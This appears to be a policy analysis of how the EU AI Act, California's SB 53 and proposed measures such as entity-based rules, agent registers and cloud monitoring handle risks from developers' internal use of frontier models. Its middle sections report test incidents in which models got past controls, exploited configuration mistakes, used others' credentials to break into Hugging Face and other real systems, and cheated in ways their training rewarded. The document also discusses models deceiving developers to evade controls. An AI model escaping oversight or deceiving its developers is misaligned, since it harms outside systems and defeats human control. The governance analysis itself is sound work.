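The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, under the same conditions as for a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use. A developer could therefore use a small model to sort its meeting notes without taking on a model provider's duties. The exception wouldn't apply if the developer used that model to screen its own job applicants, because hiring affects their rights.

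Frontier models get no such exception, because models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. But the same recital excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A developer could argue that using a model to write code for its researchers still counts as research. The exclusion seems better read as ending once staff rely on the model for everyday work, because the company is then using the model as well as developing it.

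Even this reading leaves gaps. A recital helps courts interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself. Also, if an American developer uses an unreleased model only in California, it may not be putting anything into service in the EU, even though the model could still attack a European company's computers.

California deals with internal use more directly. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

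SB 53 also requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents. Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that one type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. This exception is reasonable, since researchers would otherwise have to report successful experiments, but companies and the state may disagree about what a test was designed to produce. For example, a test of whether a model can find software flaws isn't necessarily designed to test whether it will escape.

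### When a developer needs a deployer's controls

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. In each case, the developer was using its own model, so no vendor or customer could have supplied the missing controls.

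OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company hadn't applied the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. When OpenAI later ran the model with the ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure in the test fell more than 100-fold. This is strong evidence that the behaviour depended on the whole system, although OpenAI has an interest in showing that its public products are safer.

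OpenAI couldn't simply have used all its customer safeguards in the test, because testers often need to weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. They therefore need stronger protection around the model. Most of that protection would be familiar to a company that uses AI: strict limits on access, constant monitoring, and a person with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but that kind of monitoring wasn't running on the test.

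Staff had also seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related incident in early July didn't know their full significance. The company has since clarified when staff must raise concerns, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The retailer needs similar rules for its hiring tool, on a much smaller scale.

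Anthropic's problem was closer to poor supplier management. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since added a system that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Anthropic also judged that its models had stayed focused on their assigned exercises and were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

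Anthropic checked transcripts of its recent internal tests of unreleased models and found that models had made use of configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in outside the test environment. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolation software to reach outside resources without permission.

Singhal argues that safety frameworks and laws treat the model as the sole cause of such failures, and that talk of a model "going rogue" obscures the role of the people who gave it tasks, tools and limits. The incidents support much of this argument, because people decided which safeguards to run and who would hear about early warnings. But better organisation wouldn't have removed the need for better models. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of the cheating that led to the attack, and is changing that training.

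### Duties for the most capable systems

Goemans and colleagues propose that a company should test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if its product is much more capable than the model inside it. The proposal wouldn't affect most system providers, including the hiring tool's vendor, because ranking applications doesn't make a model more dangerous. It would apply to a company that built an unusually powerful coding agent on somebody else's model.

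That company would have to pay for specialised tests that few businesses outside the large developers can run. The main objection is that there is no accepted way to measure how much a system adds to its model, so a company might have to run the expensive tests just to find out whether it has the duty.

Legislators could start with products sold for finding security flaws or doing AI research, since their sellers already know what they are for. The model's developer could share its test methods so that each company wouldn't have to invent its own. The rule would still miss a dangerous system that somebody builds privately and never sells.

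### Regulating the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation applies to the organisation that develops or uses AI rather than to each model or system. Goemans and colleagues draw on a 2025 report by Ball and Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Entity-based rules might require internal reporting channels, a safety committee and clear responsibility for decisions, or go further and require a company to register or obtain a licence.

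This approach is the best fit for developers that use their own models. A rule about who can stop a dangerous test applies whether or not the company releases the model, and it doesn't depend on where the model ends and the system begins. The approach could also require a company to review a new agent design or a large increase in computing power before using it.

Companies would need more compliance staff, and a licence could protect large developers from smaller competitors. The main objection is that a company can have every required committee and still run a dangerous test. OpenAI had an incident response plan before the attack, and afterwards it had to improve the plan and how staff used it. An inspector would therefore need to check how the company handled real warnings as well as whether it had the right documents.

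Entity-based rules also do little about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Gardhouse and colleagues add that California and New York focus on large developers, which may leave out a smaller company with a highly capable agent. A regulator could lower the size threshold, but more small companies would then bear the cost of complying.

### Identifying agents

If every agent had a unique identifier, other companies could tell which organisation was responsible for it. The hiring tool's messages to the reference-checking agent might identify both the retailer and the vendor, and both sides would record the exchange. If the reference-checking agent then contacted an applicant's current employer, an investigator could trace the request without first persuading three companies to search their servers.

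A register of AI agents, with permanent records of their activity, would help divide responsibility between the agents' users and suppliers. Software companies would have to agree on a common standard and adapt their products, and someone would have to run the register and keep it trustworthy. Permanent records could also expose what the people behind the agents do online, especially if individuals used agents for private tasks.

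The central weakness of agent identification is that a malicious or escaped agent has no reason to identify itself honestly. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used other people's credentials. Websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but that wouldn't stop an agent with stolen credentials and might shut out harmless agents that lack identification. Identification is more useful for tracing ordinary mistakes, which are the retailer's most likely problem. It works best with permission limits, because knowing who sent 280 mistaken rejections doesn't prevent more from being sent.

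### Watching the cloud

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could look for signs that a customer is using a model to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues describe three methods: verifying customers' identities, automatically checking some of their content, and looking for unusual patterns in computing use. These methods mainly address inference gains, because anyone who runs a small model thousands of times to make it much more capable has to obtain the computing power to do so.

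Checking content would be expensive and could expose confidential data, including the CVs that pass through the hiring tool. Monitoring computing use intrudes less on privacy, but legitimate work also produces sudden peaks. The vendor's use might increase tenfold when shops recruit for Christmas.

False alarms are a serious problem when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are planning an attack, and its monitoring catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The provider would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real cases. If it investigated only customers who were also flagged by a second, independent check with the same error rates, it would expect about eight real cases and ten false alarms. This supports Goemans and colleagues' suggestion that the methods would work best in combination, though real checks are rarely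 independent.

The main doubt about cloud oversight is whether it is legally and commercially feasible at the necessary scale. Providers would have to coordinate, or a customer suspected by one provider could move to another. A small model can also run on a company's own computers, outside any cloud provider's oversight. Identity checks for the largest purchases of computing power would be the least intrusive first step, but they wouldn't detect that a verified customer's own agent had escaped its limits.
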